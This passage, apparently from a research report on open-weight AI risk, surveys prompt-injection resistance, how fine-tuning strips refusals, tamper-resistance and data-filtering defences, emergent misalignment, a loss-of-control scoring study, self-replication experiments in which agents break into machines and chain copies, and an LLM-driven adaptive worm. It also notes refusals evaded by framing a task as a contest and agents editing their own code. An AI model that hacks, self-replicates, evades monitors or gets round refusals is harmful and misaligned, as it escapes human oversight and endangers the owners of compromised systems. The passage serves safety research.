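Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI wrote, the model scored significantly below even Opus 4.6, which fits Epoch's warning about public benchmarks. CAISI still judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, both overall and in cyber.

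CAISI also tested how well GLM-5.2 resists hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an agent will read. None of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried succeeded, even when it chose the best one for each situation. CAISI then used a program that keeps generating new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the US closed ones. This second test is weak evidence for a ranking because it covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

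Resistance to hijacking normally makes an agent safer, since it stops strangers from taking the agent over. If the agent has been abandoned, this resistance could also be a disadvantage, because defenders would have a harder time stopping the agent by leaving instructions where it would read them.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber questions but none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit step by step. SaferAI, a safety organisation, found no refusals in its cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The two results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's exploit tasks, were not openly malicious. Neither organisation altered the model's weights for its tests.

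Price matters as well as skill for an agent that has to cover its own costs. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, cost $1.19. A user could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but repetition helps only if the model has some chance of success.

### Absolute thresholds and relative rank

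A model can be well behind the frontier and still be capable enough for a particular harmful task. One example is GLM-5.3, which followed GLM-5.2 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on cyber tasks and six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

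Later that month Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, though not the best model at hacking, had turned security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working one-click exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before the update reaches users, so anyone who reads the code may be able to work out which flaw it repairs and attack people who are still waiting for the update.

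Rank matters when defenders have a better model than attackers. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In the Firefox case, however, developers had already written the fixes, and users were exposed because the update hadn't reached them. A more capable model would help defenders in that situation only if it shortened the wait for the update.

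Thresholds can also be reassuring, because a model that falls short of one fails, however small its lag. One of AISI's simulated networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 on average, then stalled, so a plan that depended on it finishing the whole attack without help would fail. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. If the problem was sustaining the plan, a better harness might get it further. The network also had no active defenders, so finishing the attack there would not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

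### Training a comparable model from scratch

A company or state can train its own capable model instead of downloading the weights of an existing one. The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls as methods and data improve. If that level takes C operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will take C/rᵗ operations after t years.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If the number of operations needed to match GPT-4 falls threefold a year, after two years it is a ninth as large, about 2.2 × 10²⁴. If it falls sixteenfold a year, it is 1/256 as large, about 8 × 10²². The second figure is slightly less than Epoch's estimate for Baichuan 1-13B, a small model that a Chinese company trained in 2023.

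If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the original training run would cost about $28 million. Two years later it would cost about $3.1 million at the slower rate and $110,000 at the faster one. Staff, data and failed attempts would add to all three figures. A well-funded start-up could afford the work at the slower rate, and a few skilled people with savings might be able to afford it at the faster one.

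The estimate that Kembery used for small models, a halving every 8.4 months, supports the slower rate. That is about 2.7-fold a year, with a confidence interval of 1.9-fold to 4.8-fold, which excludes sixteenfold. Comparisons of individual models can support either rate. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored higher on Epoch's index with less than a sixth of the computing power, a fall of at least 2.8-fold a year. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from June 2024, used about a fiftieth of GPT-4's computing power and scored 119.5, compared with 121.8 for GPT-4's June 2023 version. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and treating the scores as equal gives a fall of about twentyfold a year.

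The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. Kembery's estimate tracks how well models predict text for a given amount of computing power. A comparison of benchmark scores also includes gains from better training examples, later training stages and tuning to the tests, but it leaves out the cost of any larger model whose outputs the small model learned from. An estimate of what a newcomer could build should include every shortcut the newcomer can use, though a good benchmark score may still overstate what the small model can do in practice.

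An independent developer may not need to train a model from scratch. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the stages after pre-training. Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 therefore already had the most expensive part of GLM-5.3. They still lacked Z.ai's data and methods, and scaling up post-training also takes computing power. But a rule that applies only to large pre-training runs would not have covered this improvement.

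### How distillation shortens the path

A developer who trains on raw text has to work out which data and training methods produce a useful ability. Distillation replaces some of that search with examples from a model that already has the ability. The new model may copy the stronger model's answers, reasoning or tool use, so its developer avoids many of the experiments the first developer ran.

Distillation also lets developers of open models benefit from closed frontier models. Many observers believe that it explains much of the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories, although several of those laboratories deny this, as Tom's Hardware reports. If the observers are right, competitors can use each new closed model to improve their own as soon as they can buy access to it.

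Closed laboratories can make it harder for others to catch up. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and developers increasingly hide a model's full reasoning from users. The US government has also tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware puts the lag before these changes at three to six months and gives an estimate that it could grow to nine months.

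Shortly before, the gap seemed to be closing. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that in September Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of about 4.4 months. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data on the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate. It found that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. A change in chip rules or in access to closed models could invalidate that forecast, so it would be unwise to plan around either a closing gap or a permanent nine-month lead.

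Neither kind of restriction affects models that people have already downloaded. If distillation were slower, open models would reach the next threshold later, which could help defenders a great deal, but they would not fall back below a threshold they had already passed.

### From data centres to a single graphics card

The best open-weight models are often too large for most people to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. On Mozilla's chart, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one GPU scores 23 points below. Lag estimates based on the largest open-weight models therefore understate the gap for someone with modest equipment.

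This hardware gap also closes over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI performance from a year or less before. The finding predates the very large open models of 2026, and running a model once on a home computer is easier than running an agent on it for months. If the pattern holds, a capability that now needs a data centre would be available on a single home computer in roughly a year. Authorities could still trace large chip purchases, but hardly every owner of a gaming computer.

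### Scores for loss of control

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* describes an attempt to measure how close a model comes to conditions in which people could lose control of it, whereas lags and training costs concern only what models can do. The framework uses three factors, which are misaligned motive (aims that depart from what people intended), harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. The researchers divided these into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, cyber skill and deception. They gave 29 kinds of task to 13 models, ten of them open-weight.

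The study multiplies the three factor scores, on the assumption that loss of control requires all three factors at once. If any factor is zero, so is the total. Multiplication also turns moderate scores into small totals, so a model with 0.5 on every factor gets 0.125 overall. The study's totals range from 0.06 to 0.17, equivalent to equal scores of about 0.39 and 0.55 on each factor. These totals are not probabilities, and values far below 1 are less reassuring than they look.

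The formula also fits poorly outside a laboratory. An agent that nobody monitors doesn't need skill at evasion, so that factor is effectively 1, and the model with 0.5 on every factor scores 0.25. If the operator also gives it a harmful goal, it doesn't need a motive of its own, so that factor becomes 1 too and the score rises to 0.5. The published scores may therefore greatly understate the danger from a model that somebody deliberately sets loose.

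To test whether the scores predict behaviour, the researchers ran 400 simulated cases. They counted a failure only when the model completed the risky task and an older model, GPT-4.1, did not detect it when checking the record. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. Because the test covered only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.95. Across individual scenarios the correlation was 0.57, so the scores accounted for about a third of the variation in failures. The researchers also built the scores and the scenarios from the same list of aspects, which made some agreement likely from the start.

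Some of the instructions were close to direct requests for the failure. One told an agent to save a piece of attack code in a hidden folder and leave this out of its report. A model's compliance with such an instruction is evidence of obedience as much as of any motive of its own. This weakens the study as evidence about spontaneous escape, but a malicious operator would want a model that obeys such instructions.

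In the simulated cases, too, risk did not simply rise with capability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, yet GPT-5.2 failed much less often, a difference the researchers attribute to monitoring evasion. Turning on extended reasoning raised the Qwen models' motive scores by 18 to 33 percent. Models differed little in hazardous knowledge but a lot in their ability to act autonomously or carry out cyberattacks.

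Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32 percent of the cases. Further training against its weaknesses reduced that to 25 percent, and a monitor given information about those weaknesses brought it down to 22 percent. At half a byte per weight, the model needs about 13.5 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. Dickson's colleagues at Constellation expected dangerous abilities and tendencies to appear first in the most capable closed models. That may still be true of the abilities, but a small model that anyone can download already shows some of the tendencies.

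## Experiments on whether safeguards survive release

The extra training made Qwen3.5-27B fail less often by changing its weights, which anyone who downloads the model can change again. Outside a laboratory, a safeguard is useful only if it still works after other people retrain the model.

### Safeguards around a model and inside it

A hosted model's filters, monitoring and account bans depend on the company's machines, so they do not apply to downloaded copies of the weights. Developers can publish a filter alongside the weights, but users can choose not to run it. The UK AI Security Institute still considers such filters useful against accidents and unskilled users.

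Other safeguards are part of the weights, so every copy includes them. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, suppress a body of knowledge after the model has learned it, or leave that knowledge out of the training data. Refusal training is the shallowest of these. A model gains most of its knowledge during pre-training, and later training usually adds a thin layer that affects when the model uses that knowledge. Further training can change this layer and leave the knowledge intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that calls the layer a "wrapper".

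People already remove open-weight models' refusals on a large scale. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models without their guardrails. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

### Training against tampering

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR, a method for making safeguards harder to train away. In methods of this kind, the developer simulates tampering with the model during training and adjusts the weights to make the tampering less effective.

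O'Brien and colleagues report that two other research groups later tested TAR and found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning. It also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks, and it took a lot of computing power.

Other defences have a similar record. Their inventors often report that a defence withstands hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last for several hundred training steps and many fail within dozens. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples, so a few hundred steps can take only minutes. One likely reason for the gap is that inventors train a defence against a narrow set of attacks, while outsiders can try different ones.

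### Filtering the training data

If a model has never learned something, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave one model all the data and, for the others, first removed documents that might teach them about biological weapons.

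A simple program searched every document for terms on a list, and more than 90 percent passed. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on multiple-choice biology questions that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. A model can beat chance on such tests without knowing the biology. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, while guessing would score 25 percent. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no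 better than chance. They also showed no loss of general knowledge.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models remained substantially resistant to relearning it. Earlier defences had withstood less than a tenth as much hostile training.

The contrast was even clearer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but did not change the filtered models' scores.

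Ten thousand steps is still a small obstacle in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have more difficulty getting good training data. The dataset they used, along with two similar ones and their tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make. But datasets are as easy to copy as models, so this obstacle lasts only until someone shares a suitable dataset.

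Filtering also has a weakness that attackers can exploit without hostile training. When filtered models were given a passage containing the answer, they used it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering worked better across the range of attacks than either defence alone. No defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

Other groups have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering training data works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well on narrow scientific topics and on tendencies such as toxicity. Comparisons are difficult because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed.

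### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work on the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. The team assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing time who could retrain a finished model but could not build one of this quality from scratch.

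Refusals disappeared easily. Further training brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero, and the model's scores on general tests held up.

Raising the model's dangerous abilities was harder. Its biology scores improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had learned to search the web better. The model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one internal test and scored lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3 overall. It could not match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

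In cybersecurity, the extra training made hardly any difference. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, but its scores on harder professional puzzles changed by less than the margin of error. They estimated it would need 367 attempts at each of those puzzles to solve three-quarters of them. On simulated networks, where it had to explore and carry out an attack in several steps, it solved nothing without hints.

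OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" level of danger in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also judged that the release would add little to what other open models could already do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this second argument has a weakness, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

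The study also offers some evidence about filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that the model performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had the same data reduction. This does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because a model can still learn plenty from half a dataset.

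### Whether filtering could limit autonomy

The work on tampering, filtering and gpt-oss mostly measures misuse and provides much less evidence about loss of control. OpenAI's safety framework tracks a third category, self-improvement, which is closer to that concern, but Wallace and colleagues left it out. They considered gpt-oss far from dangerous in this category and thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

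When gpt-oss failed at hacking, most of its mistakes had little to do with security. It waited too long for slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches. These faults also matter for autonomy, because an agent with them would have trouble keeping itself running. But they are ordinary weaknesses that every developer is trying to fix, and no safeguard caused them. Ten months later, GLM-5.2 could get partway through AISI's simulated network attack without special training, though that was a different test.

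Filtering is poorly suited to preventing this kind of progress. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. Autonomy fits neither category, because an agent that rents a server, installs software, pays a bill and recovers from an error uses skills that appear throughout programming manuals, public code and technical forums. Filtering out one area of biology already removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. Filtering out everything that teaches a model to write and repair programs would remove far more and leave a model that few people would want to use.

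A narrower filter might remove accounts of AI systems evading shutdown or copying themselves. This could make a model less likely to think of such plans on its own, although filtering has worked poorly on other tendencies. It would do little against an operator who explained the plan to the model. The agent could also look up any missing technical details, just as the filtered biology models used the passages they were given.

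Casper and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of filtering abilities that are useful for both harm and protection. Their example is hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Nearly every skill an autonomous agent needs can also be used for both.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in ways that nobody intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to ordinary programming requests. Each answer contained an undisclosed security flaw, such as file permissions that were too loose.

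The model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it suggested violence as a way to make quick money, told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow task.

How often a model gives misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. GPT-4o gave them about 20 percent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

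The outcome also depends on the fine-tuning method. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, which needs less computing power, trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table compares their results with those of the original study on the same eight questions.

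| Model | Narrow training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | about 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | about 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Insecure code, LoRA | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Insecure code, LoRA | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Insecure code, full fine-tuning | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | Harmful medical advice, full fine-tuning | about 22% |

Fine-tuning on insecure code produced the effect only with LoRA, the cheaper method. This matters in practice because most people outside large companies use LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt needed eight high-end chips for full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-weight model and one smaller chip for LoRA. With openly harmful medical advice, full fine-tuning did not prevent the effect. The study covers a single family of models, and some of its results come from a single training run.

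Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion weights. They trained some copies of each model on secure code and others on insecure code, then asked them to complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

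Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned than their counterparts trained on secure code in both training runs. Three others did so in one run. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B each have more than 200 billion weights, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models (correlation 0.67). Small models are therefore a poor guide to what fine-tuning may do to the largest open-weight models, which are also the most capable. But the comparison included only 12 open models, so 200 billion weights is a rough threshold at best.

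A single rate also doesn't show which kinds of misbehaviour occurred. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate differed widely in which behaviours they showed. Earlier research they cite found that training on wrong advice tends to make a model recommend harmful things, while training on insecure code tends to make it violate privacy and, more worryingly for the risk of uncontrolled AI, seek control.

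Even so, these experiments measure only what a model writes in reply to a prompt. Schreiber and Goldstein included prompts about power and self-preservation, but a model that completes a sentence with a wish to survive may not try to avoid shutdown when it runs as an agent.

### What this means for well-meaning users

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own code would include some insecure examples by accident, because real code contains security flaws. A few such examples probably do no harm. Drake and Eberstadt cite an experiment on GPT-4o in which about 75 percent of the code examples had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared. For health advice, about 25 percent bad examples was enough. A clinic that trained a model on unchecked advice from the internet would therefore have a much smaller margin for error than a software company.

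Stopping the training earlier often helps. In five of the seven runs in which Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect, they could stop before misalignment appeared and keep at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task; in the other two, they kept 75 and 87 percent. But they found the stopping point by repeatedly comparing each model with a copy trained on secure code. A user who doesn't know the data is bad has no reason to make such a copy, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss this kind of damage.

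Some remedies can also make misalignment worse or merely hide it. Drake and Eberstadt identified a pattern of internal activity associated with misaligned answers and pushed a model away from it while training the model on harmful medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 24 to 50 percent. Domingues and colleagues mention other treatments after which the model passes the usual tests but misbehaves when a particular context triggers it.

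For careful users, the more common danger is probably removing a safeguard by accident. Training on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, so harmless data can remove a safeguard without the user noticing. If the user then gives the model tools and leaves it running, the developer's tests of the original release no longer apply to the system in operation.

### What remains unsolved

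Casper and colleagues, including staff of the UK AI Security Institute, set out 16 open technical problems. The most basic is whether any safeguard built into a model's weights can seriously hinder an attacker, given that thousands of steps of training to remove it may cost only tens of dollars. An attacker with enough data and training can undo any such safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal expensive.

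Researchers lack a standard way to measure how hard it is to remove a model's safeguards. They can count training steps, examples, computing power or human effort, and a defence may look strong by one measure and weak by another. Most tests use only fine-tuning, although people can also weaken safeguards by merging or compressing models. Proposals to release models in tiers according to demonstrated safety would need more reliable tests.

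Few developers publish tests of whether their safeguards survive release. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025. The developers of six families mentioned filtering or curating data for safety, and none mentioned training models to resist tampering. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when someone deliberately retrains the model for harm. The other developers may have done such work without describing it.

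Tracing a modified model is difficult too. Some developers can put a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into a model's weights or the text it produces, but common changes such as fine-tuning and compression can make the watermarks in text undetectable. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one descends from the other, but mapping all the models on Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons. People investigating an abandoned agent would often have only its messages, since they would have to find the machine running it before they could examine the weights. A newer method infers a model's ancestry from its behaviour alone, which would suit that situation better, but it would still have to work on models whose owners had tried to disguise them.

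## Experiments on self-replication

An abandoned agent becomes much harder to stop if it can set up copies of itself on other machines. To do this unaided, it must get into a machine, transfer its weights and harness, and start the copy. The copy must then be able to do the same. Between December 2024 and October 2026, researchers tested more and more of this sequence, starting with agents that already had access to the target machines.

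### Copying without a break-in

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open-weight models a simple harness and told them to replicate themselves. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B produced a separate, working copy of itself in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did so in nine.

Ten trials are too few to say which model was better. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 24 to 76 percent for the Llama model and from 60 to 98 percent for the Qwen model. The task was also fairly easy. It took about 30 steps, most of them ordinary commands that language models handle well, and the agents did not have to hack anything, earn money or hide. They did look for ways around problems, for example by ending a conflicting program or restarting the system.

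In March 2025 the same group tested 32 models, again with ten trials each. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* defines self-replication as creating "a running, separated copy of itself" with the same functions, on a device the system can already access. The copy had to answer requests and keep working if the original stopped.

Eleven of the 32 systems replicated themselves. The success rate rose with size, from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion weights, which can run on a personal computer, to 70 percent for one with 123 billion. No model that scored below 39 on LiveBench, a general benchmark, succeeded. The researchers also made the task harder by removing software tools, restricting the network or leaving too little disk space, and some agents still succeeded.

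OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested more capable models on separate parts of the task and concluded that the risk was minimal. The harness may explain some of the difference. At every turn, the Fudan harness made the model list what it still lacked and plan three steps ahead, while the two companies had published few details of their own harnesses.

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, which tests the skills needed for self-replication separately. A test of the whole task doesn't show which skills a failing agent lacks. RepliBench's 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a developer's systems, installing copies on new machines and keeping access to those machines for a long time. Black and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication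 but were improving quickly.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time in 15 of the 20 task families, but a pass required only one success in ten attempts at a task. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds in 7 percent of single attempts has about an even chance of passing.

UK AISI found that leading models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but had more trouble installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. The institute also warned that a model that passes a test of each step could still fail at the whole process, because an early mistake can make every later step harder.

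### Breaking in first

In May 2026 Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added the step of breaking into the target machine. They put a small web application on the machine and planted one weakness in it. The application also stored the machine's login details, so an agent that exploited the weakness could find them and take control. The researchers named the target and told the agent to break in and install a full copy of the model and harness, but did not reveal the weakness or explain how to move the files.

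A run counted as a success if the new copy of the model answered requests, even if it never attacked another machine. The Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models have no access to theirs, so agents using them copied Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model running the agent | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
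| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

Excluding refusals makes sense for estimating what a determined operator could do, since they can reword the request or try again. Air and colleagues found that the Qwen models refused inconsistently, and that describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety test could get round the refusals. Refusals matter more when nobody is there to try again, because each new copy reads the same instructions, and if it refuses, that line of copies ends. Qwen3.5-122B refused 327 out of 421 times in the tests against the third machine in a chain.

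Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both succeeded in a third of the runs they did not refuse, but these results are only roughly comparable because GPT-5.4 had to install a model of about 119 gigabytes, while Qwen3.6-27B only had to move its own smaller weights and could hand the installation to a second agent with an empty memory. There were also so few runs that the true success rate for either model could be anywhere from about 20 to 50 percent.

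Most of the Claude models had more trouble getting a copy working than hacking the target. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months later, took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 working copies. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from getting better at moving large files, installing software and fixing faults. Customers pay for these skills, so developers have a strong incentive to keep improving them.

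The copies that Opus 4.6 left behind were Qwen models. Opus 4.6's 81 percent success rate therefore applies only to the first step of an outbreak, and later steps would depend on the weaker Qwen model. Anthropic could cut off the Opus agent, but this would not stop any copy already running.

### Chains of copies

Self-replication continues only if new copies make further copies. In most of the chain tests, Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine on which an agent had installed a working copy, then restarted that machine as the attacker. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 10 of 114 runs against a second machine and, excluding refusals, 6 of 94 against a third. In a stricter test, the agent had to launch the next attack itself once the new copy was working. Qwen3.5-122B did so in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16, about 6 percent each.

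One demonstration used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the American machine and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy did the same to the Indian one. Each target had a different weakness. After 2 hours and 41 minutes, the model was running on all four machines. The researchers then ended the test, although the last copy was still working.

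The researchers had made the route easier by giving each copy's next target the same name. Success was also far from certain. If each step works one time in three, all three work about one time in 27.

The targets had no firewall, no limit on repeated attempts and no intrusion detection. Real web applications rarely store a machine's login details where an outsider could reach them. Outside a laboratory, an agent would also have to find machines that are weakly protected and have enough graphics memory to run the model. Air and colleagues think this search would probably be the main bottleneck.

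In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested doing so. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. Companies typically take about ten days to detect an intruder, according to a security firm's figures that Air and colleagues cite. A spreading agent would leave traces, such as very large file transfers and unexpected GPU use, but companies that work with AI see both every day.

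Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, who considers the pace of improvement the new part of the result. That seems right, because the researchers gave every generation of models the same task and the success rates rose sharply. Success against planted weaknesses is little evidence of how an agent would do against a well-defended company.

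### A worm that works out its own attacks

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by repairing the flaws those attacks use. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to devise an attack for each machine it targets. The team, led from the University of Toronto, used an open-weight model from 2025 without retraining it. The model runs on a single data-centre GPU.

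The team released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. Each run lasted seven days without human direction. On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, about 62 percent of the network. The longest chains of copies ran to seven generations.

Most of the machines had no GPU, so the copies on them relied on a model running elsewhere. The worm is designed to run that model on infected machines that have GPUs. In the main runs, however, the researchers supplied a shared pool of GPUs, because they had only 30 and wanted to run several networks at once. Guan and colleagues tested the complete installation, including the model, in a separate experiment, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. The evidence that the worm can spread its own model therefore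 comes from this smaller test, since the network runs showed only the agent software spreading.

The worm often failed on a single attempt. It identified the flaw in 82 percent of attempts and gained control in 44 percent. Once it had control, it copied itself 88 percent of the time. In *Import AI 467*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark gives rounded figures of 80, 53 and 88 percent, which multiply to his success rate of about 37 percent for a full attack.

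Clark's figure is 53 percent and the preprint's is 44 percent, probably because Clark's counts only attempts in which the worm had already found the flaw. If the worm found the flaw in 82 percent of all attempts and gained control in 44 percent of all attempts, it gained control in about 54 percent of those in which it found the flaw. The full attack then succeeds about 39 percent of the time (0.44 × 0.88). If the 44 percent instead excludes attempts that missed the flaw, the full attack succeeds about 32 percent of the time (0.82 × 0.44 × 0.88).

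The worm reached more of the network than these rates might suggest because its copies made repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 37 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 60 percent after two attempts and 75 percent after three. But some machines were much harder to compromise than others, so repeated attempts on the hardest ones often failed for the same reason.

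The 88 percent success rate is partly due to the harness. The agent kept making syntax errors when it tried to install itself unaided, so the researchers wrote tools that handled the routine parts of copying. Air and colleagues tested agents with general-purpose harnesses, so their lower success rates are a better guide to what someone could do with software that anyone can download.

Three additional machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could read published descriptions of these flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A model downloaded years ago could therefore remain useful to attackers even after everyone has fixed the flaws it learned about in training.

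The network suited the worm because every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach all the others, and none ran antivirus software, an active firewall or intrusion detection. But Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. It took about five days to reach half the machines because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. An ordinary worm can spread far faster, so defenders would have more time to respond to this one.

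Several times, the agent changed its own code after a failed attempt. The researchers expected that any safeguard within the agent's reach might fail, and they kept the containment controls outside the virtual machines.

### Televisions and ovens

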